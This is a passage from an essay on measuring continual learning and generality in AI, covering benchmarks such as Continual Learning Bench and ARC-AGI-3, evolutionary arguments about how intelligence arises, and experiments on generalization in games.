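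It is also unclear how far the finding extends to the largest systems. Dohare and colleagues needed a thousand to ten thousand times the computation of training one network, and they say a systematic study of this kind on large language models was not feasible.

### Continual Learning Bench

A long sequence of photographs still can't show whether experience makes a system better at its work, because learning to tell cats from houses does little to help it tell stop signs from school buses. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring this improvement in systems based on language models.

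In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, the Berkeley PhD student who leads the project, explains why a series of existing exam questions doesn't work as a test of continual learning. His example is the AIME, a mathematics exam for American school students. Its questions are independent, so someone who has just solved the first probably won't do much better on the second. Even a perfect learner would show little improvement, while a model that already knew the mathematics would get a high score without learning anything.

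Asawa and colleagues therefore accept a task only if it has headroom, meaning that a system starts well below the best possible score and cannot close the gap with general knowledge. The task's problems must also share hidden structure that a system can discover and reuse, and the system must get feedback it can learn from. Two or three experts in the field then check whether the task is realistic.

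In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. A new employee would need many queries on the first day and few by the end of the week. Halfway through the task, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks involve work in one codebase, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts, and poker against opponents with predictable weaknesses.

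A strong model could do well on all of these without learning, so the researchers run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other they wipe its memory before every problem. The difference between the two scores is the *gain*. They divide this by the most the system could have gained to get the *normalised gain*. If a system averages 0.6 without memory and 0.7 with it, and the maximum score is 1, it has gained 0.1 of a possible 0.4, so its normalised gain is 25 percent.

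That is about what the best system achieved. In the table, reward measures a system's overall performance on a scale where GPT-5.4 without memory scores 0.

| System | Reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in its input | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, a coding agent | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history in its input | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
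| Gemini 3 Flash, full history in its input | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE, a dedicated memory system | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Leaving the whole history in the model's input worked better than most of the systems designed to manage memory. ACE cost twice as much as the top system and gained a third as much. The benchmark needs both measures because a system can learn a fair amount and still do poorly overall, as the Sonnet model with a notepad did.

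Results varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The top system clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but showed little or no gain in poker, the codebase and the disease studies. Some failures were basic. In one sales forecast, an agent concluded its estimate had been too high, lowered it, decided the new one was too low, and went back to the original figure instead of trying something in between.

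Later models have done better. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa reports that Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Claude Fable to show that the model, managing its own memory, outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet.

The gain measure improves on a single score, but it does not fully separate learning from prior training. A model's ability to use its history comes from pre-training, so a better-trained model could gain more without any improvement in the learning algorithm. The benchmark is also small. With 12 systems and six tasks, the formula for the margin of error would give 0.72 if scores ran from 0 to 1. The sequences contain only tens of problems, and Asawa asks whether leaving everything in the input would still work over hundreds or thousands. He also expects systems that update their weights to do better in the long run, but the benchmark has not yet tested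 any.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

Real experience does not come divided into tasks, so researchers who build a benchmark have to decide what counts as one. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested how much that decision matters. They trained a model to forecast traffic using 40 weeks of data from a Czech internet provider. They divided the data into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days (roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks) and kept the model and training budget the same.

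They compared four methods. Fine-tuning continues training on each new task. Experience Replay mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks. Elastic Weight Consolidation protects the weights that mattered most for those tasks, and Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving its old outputs. The table shows backward transfer, which is how much later training improved forecasts on earlier tasks. A negative number means later training made those forecasts worse.

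| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience Replay | 1.67 | 0.45 | −1.95 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.10 | −5.65 |

A researcher who used 9-day or 30-day tasks would conclude that Experience Replay is the best of the four methods, but with 44-day tasks it ranks third and does harm. Every method's forecasting error was also more than twice as large with 44-day tasks as with 30-day tasks. However, Filat and colleagues rescaled the data separately within each task, so the changes in ranking are better evidence than the changes in error.

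Filat and colleagues used one dataset and split it in only three ways, so we don't know how common such reversals are. Researchers can easily guard against the problem by reporting results for several splits. Filat and colleagues also propose moving the boundaries by a day or so and measuring how much the pattern of differences between tasks changes, which requires no training. The 9-day split was the most sensitive to these shifts.

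In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues make the more radical proposal that evaluators put a system through long simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile, and pause its learning at intervals to test what it can do and how it tends to behave. If a system keeps learning after its release, a test at release describes only its starting point, and two copies with different users may end up behaving very differently. Evaluators could use the records of these histories and tests to train a monitor that forecasts how a copy in use will change.

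The proposal adds another kind of diversity to the test, since evaluators would have to vary the system's history as well as the problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that it may not work. Tiny differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as they do in weather, which would make long-range forecasts impossible. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some reached only after rare sequences of events. Evaluators could not rule out such a pattern however many good histories they saw, though a single bad one would prove it exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues think researchers should try the method on today's systems to find out how serious these problems are.

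### ARC-AGI-3 and learning in unfamiliar games

The best-known current test of learning on the spot is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation that continues a series Chollet began in 2019. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games come with no instructions or stated goal. A player sees a coloured grid and must work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying actions. *VISTA* (2026) notes that the levels of a game share basic rules but keep adding new ones, so players must remember what they have learned and also revise it.

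*Schema* (2026) describes the current set of 25 public and 110 hidden games and the scoring rules. An agent that completes a level earns (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15, where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. Later levels count for more, and an agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has finished. An agent that finishes a whole game scores 25 percent if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and 1 percent if it takes ten times as many.

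The emphasis on efficiency is meant to show how fast people and machines learn relative to each other, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives as one of the main hopes for the benchmark. It also makes brute force less useful. An earlier preview with six games, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, enough to map many of the game's possible positions without understanding the rules.

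People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper gave the best AI score as 0.37 percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The paper's April revision gave 0.50 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the foundation reported 30.16 percent for that model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

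The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its context (the text and images in its input). The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation treats the 62.7 percent score from it as the one to compare with others. An agent would get that score if it finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the human baseline. The other harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

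Changing the harness changed the score by 37 points with the same model. How a system stores and retrieves its experience is part of how it learns, so the higher score is a legitimate result for the whole system. But it doesn't measure how well the underlying model learns. Better memory management also doesn't always help this much, since several memory systems did poorly on Continual Learning Bench.

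It is harder to say whether the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent shows that developers have built better learners or only trained their systems more broadly. The hidden games make memorisation an unlikely explanation, and a system has to discover something in each game to finish it efficiently. However, all the games share a format, and developers can practise on the public ones and build more of the same kind. They don't publish full lists of their training environments, so outsiders can't tell how much of this they have done.

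Better vision may also account for some of the rise. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text. People no longer had the efficiency advantage in the text versions that they have in the original games. Some of the puzzles depend on space, so the text versions were not exact copies, but the result suggests that part of the original gap came from seeing the grid rather than working out the rules.

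Broad training and better learning are compatible, since a model may have learned how to explore unfamiliar games by practising on many of them. To find out how far that ability extends, researchers could test systems on games in a completely different format. They could also wipe a system's memory between levels, as Asawa and colleagues do between problems, and see how much its score falls. Until they do, the scores are good evidence that current systems can learn quickly in new games of this type, but weak evidence about other kinds of problem and no evidence about whether a system could keep learning for months. The 55 games that the foundation uses for its own evaluations would leave a margin of error of 0.18 for a single system, even if treated only as a sample of unfamiliar games.

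### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems lack the months of learning that people do at work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at tasks such as tidying up transcripts, and complained that they didn't improve. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

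He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing notes for the next, who tries to play from the notes alone. No set of notes would be good enough. He predicted that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he cited the money companies spend on training models for particular jobs as evidence of the same weakness.

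Some readers thought Patel exaggerated the obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people also seem to learn on the job by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is not so different from RL. He thought AI systems were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but were improving at both. He also thought a different problem held models back on most useful tasks, since at the time they were often just confused. A co-writer of the widely read forecast *AI 2027* largely agreed with Patel about the problem but gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up the research.

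Patel's example of a video editor who understands a channel after six months is still a more demanding test than any of the benchmarks above, although models have improved a great deal since he wrote in June 2025. The editor does one job for one employer and receives a long stream of varied and often vague feedback.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL who co-wrote the plasticity study, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build learners for this kind of stream. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only have a rough model of the world, and has to keep adjusting that model to whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton calls any simulation that people write "microscopic"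 by comparison.

Javed says the missing piece is an algorithm that can learn from one new example without catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid the problem by collecting large batches of data from many users, but someone who wants to teach a model something specific has only a single stream of data. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He suggests giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, while the system keeps adding new random units and testing whether they are useful.

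Javed adds that many researchers explored such ideas between 2016 and 2018, but for a fixed distribution of problems. He expects a method that works on a single stream to apply more generally. This view seriously challenges the idea that developers need a diverse collection, but neither he nor Sutton has yet shown a system that does what they describe. They would also have to show that an algorithm that succeeds on one stream, such as a robot's, succeeds on another, such as an office assistant's.

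### When a few tests might be enough

The formula for the margin of error assumes that we know nothing about an algorithm except its scores. Researchers usually know more than that, so they may need fewer tests than the formula implies.

Dohare and colleagues examined their networks to see why learning had slowed down. In both the image networks and the robot's network, many units had become almost permanently inactive, and the rest were doing much the same thing as each other. When they used continual backpropagation, which resets the units that contribute least, the decline stopped. This explanation doesn't depend on photographs or robots, so it gives us a reason that no score alone could provide to expect the method to work elsewhere.

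*Ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove or change one component at a time, can also distinguish a real improvement from an accident, but their results may not hold for other kinds of problems. In the same study's ablations, several popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse. The penalty on large weights worked very well for the photograph tasks but less well for the robot on the unchanging floor, because the weights became so small that the robot could not commit to a good way of walking. The researchers discovered this weakness only because they had tried a second kind of problem.

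Theory could also shorten the list of candidates, but even if it picked out a single algorithm in advance (N = 1), the margin with ten families would still be 0.43. Theory is more useful when it implies that success in one family carries over to others, for instance because the same fault causes failure in all of them. Developers then have to check that claim on problems of more than one kind, though perhaps only a few.

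The history of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, offers some support, though limited, for judging an algorithm on a few demanding tasks. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the design in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation between English and two other languages. The transformer went on to work for images, proteins and computer code, but we remember it because it succeeded. Other designs also did well on translation and did not spread in the same way, and nobody could have predicted which would spread from the 2017 results alone.

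## What the evolution of intelligence shows

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. This outer loop ran for hundreds of millions of years, selecting for animals that survived and left offspring in surroundings that varied from place to place and over time.

The inner loop, a single lifetime, has far less experience to learn from. A child who grows up in one village can become a capable farmer, lawyer or engineer, so the brain's learning algorithm does not seem to need a very varied childhood. But evolution had already shaped that algorithm over an enormous number of lives in seas, forests and grasslands. Human evolution could therefore support both the view that one stream of experience is enough to train a general learner and the view that finding such a learner takes a great variety of tests.

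### Repeating the search on computers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen credits evolution's success to a rich search with rich feedback. He points out that evolution varied brains along many dimensions at once, in large populations and over a very long time. The feedback was demanding because it depended on how well a brain design grew into a capable mind after years of seeing, moving and thinking. For example, a mutation that changed how quickly an animal forgot things was tested in every situation where the animal needed its memory.

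Carl Shulman has argued that developers with enough computing power could eventually run a very large evolutionary process that finds general intelligence. Replying in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but doubts that this would work soon. He expects the first attempts to produce simulated creatures that barely get beyond the abilities their programmers gave them. Developers could simulate the world in more detail, but that takes more computing power, and shortcuts that reduce the computation might remove something the search needed. Evolution also seems to have required many steps that had to happen one after another, and adding more computers does not shorten such a sequence.

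Benson-Tilsen also considers evolution's self-play much richer than a board game against a copy. Animals compete with their own kind, which can make evolution look like AlphaZero's training on a larger scale, but they also court, deceive, feed and teach each other. In his view, success with the simple version is therefore weak evidence that developers are close to the rich one.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power the search would need. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25, counting insects generously and allowing a factor of ten for everything else. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations for each second of simulated time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time, which gives 10^25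 × 1,000 × 10^9, or 10^37 calculations per second. Their full range, for cruder and more detailed models, runs from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 calculations per second, and another century of growth at the usual rate would have brought it only to about the bottom of that range.

Evolution was a wasteful way to search for intelligence, though. Much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Even where cleverness was useful, a larger brain required more energy and delayed adulthood, and in a very dangerous place an animal might die before it benefited from what it had learned. Developers could select for intelligence alone and use a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might make the search more efficient by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but had no good way to tell which.

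They also doubted that the simulated world would have to resemble nature closely, since one designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a savanna. Benson-Tilsen would worry that such a world leaves out something important. This is a disagreement about what a problem corpus must contain, and neither side could cite an experiment that settles it.

### How much luck was involved

Ngo points out that only creatures whose environment produced intelligence can ask how readily environments produce it. Because of this selection effect, the fact that a blind process produced intelligence in one natural world does not show that many other worlds would do just as well. Similarly, interviewing only lottery winners would not reveal how rarely tickets win, because each winner would truthfully report that one ticket was enough.

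Ngo thinks our ancestors' lives were unusual. His list of traits that may have mattered includes large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, detecting cheats, dexterous fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses. If general intelligence required most of these together, a random rich environment would probably not produce it.

Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which every animal species gets as many neurons as people have, without added weight or energy use. Only their brains can then evolve, for about a hundred million years. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become generally intelligent. He expects most would not reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from language. Others cannot handle complex tools, or would soon exploit their prey so well that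 further intelligence brought no benefit.

This is an intuition rather than a result, and Ngo points out that the selection effect applies here too. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, so they would also have had most of whatever luck led to human intelligence. Even distant species might have had some of it, if the crucial factor was as old as sexual selection.

Shulman and Bostrom asked how much this kind of objection weakens the evolutionary argument. They compared the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Whether our existence helps us choose between them depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is unsettled.

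One answer is the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. Under both possibilities, every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence favours neither. But we can still learn how easily other abilities evolve, if observers can exist without them. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers or on only 1 percent of them. Noticing that bats have it makes the first 100 times as likely as the second.

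The other answer adds the *Self-Indication Assumption*, a rule that favours theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were extremely hard to evolve, so the rule makes the second possibility almost impossible to believe. Strangely, the rule also requires anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to be certain that we live in one. People who find this unacceptable have to look at what evolved on Earth and when.

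The most useful evidence is the intelligence of animals outside our own line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories, tool use and visual communication. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. We could have existed even if octopuses and crows had not become intelligent, so getting from a simple nervous system to a mind like theirs probably does not take extraordinary luck.

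This doesn't rule out luck earlier or later in evolution. Shulman notes in a set of slides that the worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain, or that the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a person may be the hard part. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is ambiguous evidence, because humans may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the niche first. Octopus and crow brains could also be like chess programs, in that they work well but can't be developed into anything general.

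The timing of evolution limits how many hard steps it can have included. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets where *n* hard steps all happen in time, their dates are spread roughly like *n* random points over that period. The Earth has about a fifth of its period left, so all the steps fell in the first four-fifths. The chance of this is about 0.8^n, which is 21 percent for seven steps and about one in 70,000 for 50. The figure for seven matches one that Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. They conclude that evolution cannot have passed through hundreds of hard steps by luck, and that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

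These arguments count against extreme luck, but Ngo's case does not depend on odds as long as one in 10^1000. If human intelligence required ten independent traits, each with a one-in-three chance, all ten would come together about once in 59,000 tries. None of those steps would count as hard in Hanson's sense, and the full set would arise many times in a universe full of planets. But developers who had to guess which ten features to build into a training world would have serious difficulty. They can skip some obstacles, for instance by supplying human language, but Ngo thinks flexible tool use would be very difficult to simulate, and that a system might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically.

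### Byrnes's objection that people write learning algorithms

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection to the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He accepts that evolution designed the brain's learning algorithm, but he expects people to write a comparable algorithm themselves, without needing an outer loop to discover it. In the comparison he prefers, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, training a model corresponds to a person's lifetime learning, and the trained model corresponds to an adult's thinking.

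Precedent supports his view. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and the physics of air rather than evolving flying machines over many generations. People also invented the standard learning algorithms, including those used to train today's neural networks.

He explains the pattern by arguing that automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. For example, a program that recognises trucks in photographs runs in a fraction of a second but has to capture countless details about how trucks look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and they rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again. If it takes months to find out how good a learning algorithm is, an automated search will complete only a handful of trials. That may be enough to adjust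 some settings, but not to design something its programmers would never have thought of.

Byrnes raises a further difficulty with choosing problems. If developers reward a system for answering questions about a biology textbook, it can succeed by learning from the book during the test or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows, the less it needs to learn. Evolution avoided this because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the outer part of the brain has more than 100 trillion connections. Genes could not carry much knowledge of the world, so brains had to acquire it. A corpus too varied for a system to memorise would create similar pressure, though only if developers could keep finding problems whose answers the system did not already know.

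In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that Byrnes had ignored research on automated searches for learning algorithms. Gwern's examples included a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a classic RL method. Gwern also cited Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

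Byrnes answered that the search had supplied only one formula, which he calculated contained at most 104 bits of information. The rest of the system was probably thousands of lines of code that people had written, and they had deliberately chosen a search space that included known methods. He reads the bitter lesson as advice against programming in facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess. He adds that every success Sutton cites is a learning algorithm that people wrote.

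Other commenters pointed to GPT-3, which could read an article and then answer questions about it, although nobody had programmed it to learn that way. One of them agreed that progress on automated search had been weak, but concluded only that the approach might need 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a system with fixed weights could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory. Byrnes doubted this because he thought the notes would become harder to use as they accumulated, whereas someone who learns to repair bicycles acquires thousands of linked facts that come to mind when relevant.

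Later results support the commenters on the narrower point. Claude Opus 5 worked out many of the unstated rules in *Witness* with its weights unchanged, so training can produce a useful learning algorithm inside a model without anyone designing it. Byrnes's doubt about long-term learning has held up better, since even the best system in the first Continual Learning Bench results missed most of the possible gain.

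### Whether human designers still need varied tests

Even if Byrnes is right that people will write the algorithm, they will still have to find out whether it is general. One commenter proposed adding a row at the top of Byrnes's comparison, matching genomes that evolve over millions of generations with code libraries that compete over thousands of days. In that analogy, benchmarks correspond to the environments in which animals lived or died.

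Researchers can manage with far fewer trials than natural selection because they get much more information from each one. When an animal dies young, its death provides almost no information about which of its genes was responsible. A researcher can look inside a failed system, form a hypothesis and test it with a small experiment, as Dohare and colleagues did when they found inactive units in their networks.

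But the history of flight suggests that developers need more than one kind of trial. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 model wings in a small wind tunnel. The results were useful because the same physics applies inside and outside the tunnel. Nobody has an equivalent for learning. If an algorithm does well in mazes, there is no established theory for predicting how it will do in an office. Byrnes's argument implies that developers need far fewer problems than evolution did, but it doesn't justify taking all the problems from one family.

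### Evolution with goals that keep changing

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of brains, but they can evolve much simpler things on a computer and see what difference variety makes. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. The goal stayed fixed for some populations and kept changing for others. In certain cases, the changes made evolution dramatically faster. The gain was largest for what they call modularly varying goals, where each new goal shares sub-problems with the one before.

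*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. With a fixed goal, a population can get stuck on a plateau where small changes make almost no difference to fitness. When the goal changes, the plateau becomes a steep slope and the population evolves again. Repeated switching leads it to a solution made of separate parts. The speed-up is greater for harder goals. Random goals without shared parts generally give no speed-up and lead to what the paper calls "evolutionary confusion".

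This matters for Ngo's question of whether training can reach a general system by a favourable path. In these simulations, a suitable change of task created a new path.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, asked whether a varied history also prepares a population for goals it has never faced. In one experiment, they simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits with four binary inputs. A typical goal was to output 1 if the first two inputs differed or the last two did. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right answer. Some populations kept this goal for all 100,000 generations. For others, the researchers changed part of it every 20 generations, for instance from "the first two inputs differ" to "the first two inputs match".

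Circuits with the varied history developed a separate module for each sub-problem. When a familiar goal returned, they usually needed only one or two mutations to meet it, often within a single generation. Populations with the fixed history took about 12 times as many generations to adjust to the same goals. Parter and colleagues found a similar pattern in RNA, a molecule that folds into shapes, using target shapes that differed in one loop at a time.

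They then mixed equal numbers of genomes with fixed histories and genomes with varied histories, set a new goal, and recorded which group's descendants took over. The table shows how often the group with varied histories won.

| New goal | Circuits | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | about 75% | about 68% |
| One unfamiliar part, the rest familiar | about 70% | no significant advantage in speed of adaptation |
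| A random goal | about 50% | not given |

The varied history gave a real but moderate advantage, since an even match would give 50 percent. This advantage disappeared when the new goal was random. The circuits handled an unfamiliar part only when it fitted into a familiar structure, with one function for the first pair of inputs, one for the second pair and one to combine them. Variety helped among problems built in the same way, which gives developers little reason to hope that any sort of variety will produce generality.

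When Parter and colleagues gave the flexible circuits a single fixed goal and a slight reward for small size, the flexibility declined sharply within a few tens of generations, as smaller circuits that did one thing well replaced the flexible ones. If the same is true of AI systems, a long period of narrow training could undo much of what earlier varied training had achieved.

Other models give different results. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks had targets that alternated much as Parter's did, but modular structure did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the network's output affected fitness. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) treats such failures as a form of overfitting, in which a population finds quick fixes for its past environments and misses the regularities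 behind them. In its simulations, noise and a pressure towards simple designs helped populations to generalise. In Parter's circuits, a pressure towards small size hindered generalisation once the goal had stopped changing, so simplicity seems to help only while the environment varies.

None of these circuits, molecules or gene networks learns during its lifetime, so although the experiments show that an outer loop can generalise from varied goals, they do not show that variety makes it produce a learner. In principle, variety should do this when conditions change too quickly for genes to keep up, because an animal that can adjust within its lifetime then has an advantage over one with fixed habits.

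### Did an unstable climate make people adaptable?

Rick Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, has argued since the 1990s that this happened to our ancestors. Under his *variability selection* hypothesis, large brains and flexible behaviour were adaptations to changing conditions rather than to the savanna or any other single habitat. Africa's climate swung repeatedly between wet and dry, and the swings became larger over time. Lineages that could cope with change outlasted those specialised for one set of conditions.

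Some of the best evidence comes from Olorgesailie, a site in southern Kenya. For roughly 700,000 years its inhabitants made much the same large hand axes. By about 320,000 years ago, people there were making smaller and more varied tools, using colouring materials, and getting volcanic glass from dozens of kilometres away. Erosion had removed the sediments from the period in between, so Potts and his colleagues drilled a core nearby. In 2020 they reported that water and vegetation had become much less dependable from about 400,000 years ago.

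Birds provide some independent support. In 2016 Ferran Sayol and colleagues compared more than 1,200 species and found that those living in more variable conditions tended to have larger brains. But the pattern does not seem to be general. Among lemurs and their relatives, species in more seasonal habitats tend to have smaller brains, perhaps because a large brain needs energy that is hard to get when food is scarce.

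The human evidence is also mixed. Africa's climate changed so often that almost any development in the fossil record will coincide with a swing, and many other animals lived through the same swings without evolving anything like a human mind. In 2021 Manuel Will and colleagues compared fossils of our genus from the past million years with reconstructions of the climate. They found that climate explained little of the variation in brain size, and that larger brains tended to come from places with more stable climates. Competition and cooperation with other people, which make up much of Ngo's list, could have favoured intelligence in a stable climate as well as an unstable one.

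Variability selection therefore plausibly contributed to human intelligence, but the evidence is too weak to show that it was the main cause. If it did contribute, it did so through environments that changed but kept posing the same basic problems. A drought changed where our ancestors could find food and water, but they still had to find both, avoid predators and get along with one another. Parter and colleagues likewise observe that organisms in general face the same sub-goals in each new environment, but in different combinations. Our ancestors' changing world was much more like the circuits' related goals than like a series of random ones.

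## What experiments in games and simulated worlds show

In video games, researchers can control exactly how many environments an agent trains on. They train one agent on 100 levels, another on 1,000 and another on 10,000, then test each on its own training levels and on new levels from the same generator. If an agent solves 99 percent of its training levels and 67 percent of the new ones, the 32-point gap is a rough measure of how much it relied on memory. Plotting the gap against the number of training levels shows how many an agent needs before it learns something general about the game.

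### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment on CoinRun. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed them more often. They did this with both a small three-layer network and a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels each network solved.

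| Training levels | Small network, old levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, old levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. With 4,000, the deeper network performed nearly as well on new levels as on familiar ones, while the small network still did 12 points worse on new levels. All the agents trained for the same length of time, so the improvement on new levels came from more training levels, not more practice. But the number of levels needed depended on the learner. Standard ways of discouraging memorisation, such as penalising large weights or covering random patches of the image, also narrowed the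 gap between familiar and new levels for agents trained on only 500 levels.

The number of training levels needed to generalize also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent sees only the cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99 percent of those mazes and 87 percent of new ones. The gap shrank to one percentage point only when agents trained on 64,000 mazes.

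In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, scores on the training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Plausibly, the agent could not memorise 1,600 levels but had not seen enough of them to learn general skills. The researchers attribute the later rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum. In this game, at least, adding levels was enough to make the agent learn a more general method instead of memorising tricks.

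Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, and agents strongly overfitted small sets of levels in almost all of them. Cobbe and colleagues also compared two RL algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, on every game. PPO was much more consistent, but Rainbow was significantly better in several games and did badly in others. A researcher who tested only one game could have concluded that either algorithm was better, depending on the game, which supports testing on several problem families.

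All Procgen games use the same 15 actions and image size, but each agent plays only one game, so the benchmark provides much less evidence about whether skill in one game helps with another.

### XLand and its generated games

To study transfer between games, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind needed far more games than people could write by hand, so they built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the games (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). Each task combines a landscape with objects in it, a goal for each player, and other players who behave in particular ways.

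The goals consist of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid. A goal may require up to three relations at once and offer up to three alternative ways to score. In hide and seek, for example, one player scores by seeing the other, who scores by staying out of sight. The program can create more than 10^37 two-player games from about 200 relations, and more than 10^16 landscapes on a nine-by-nine grid of tiles.

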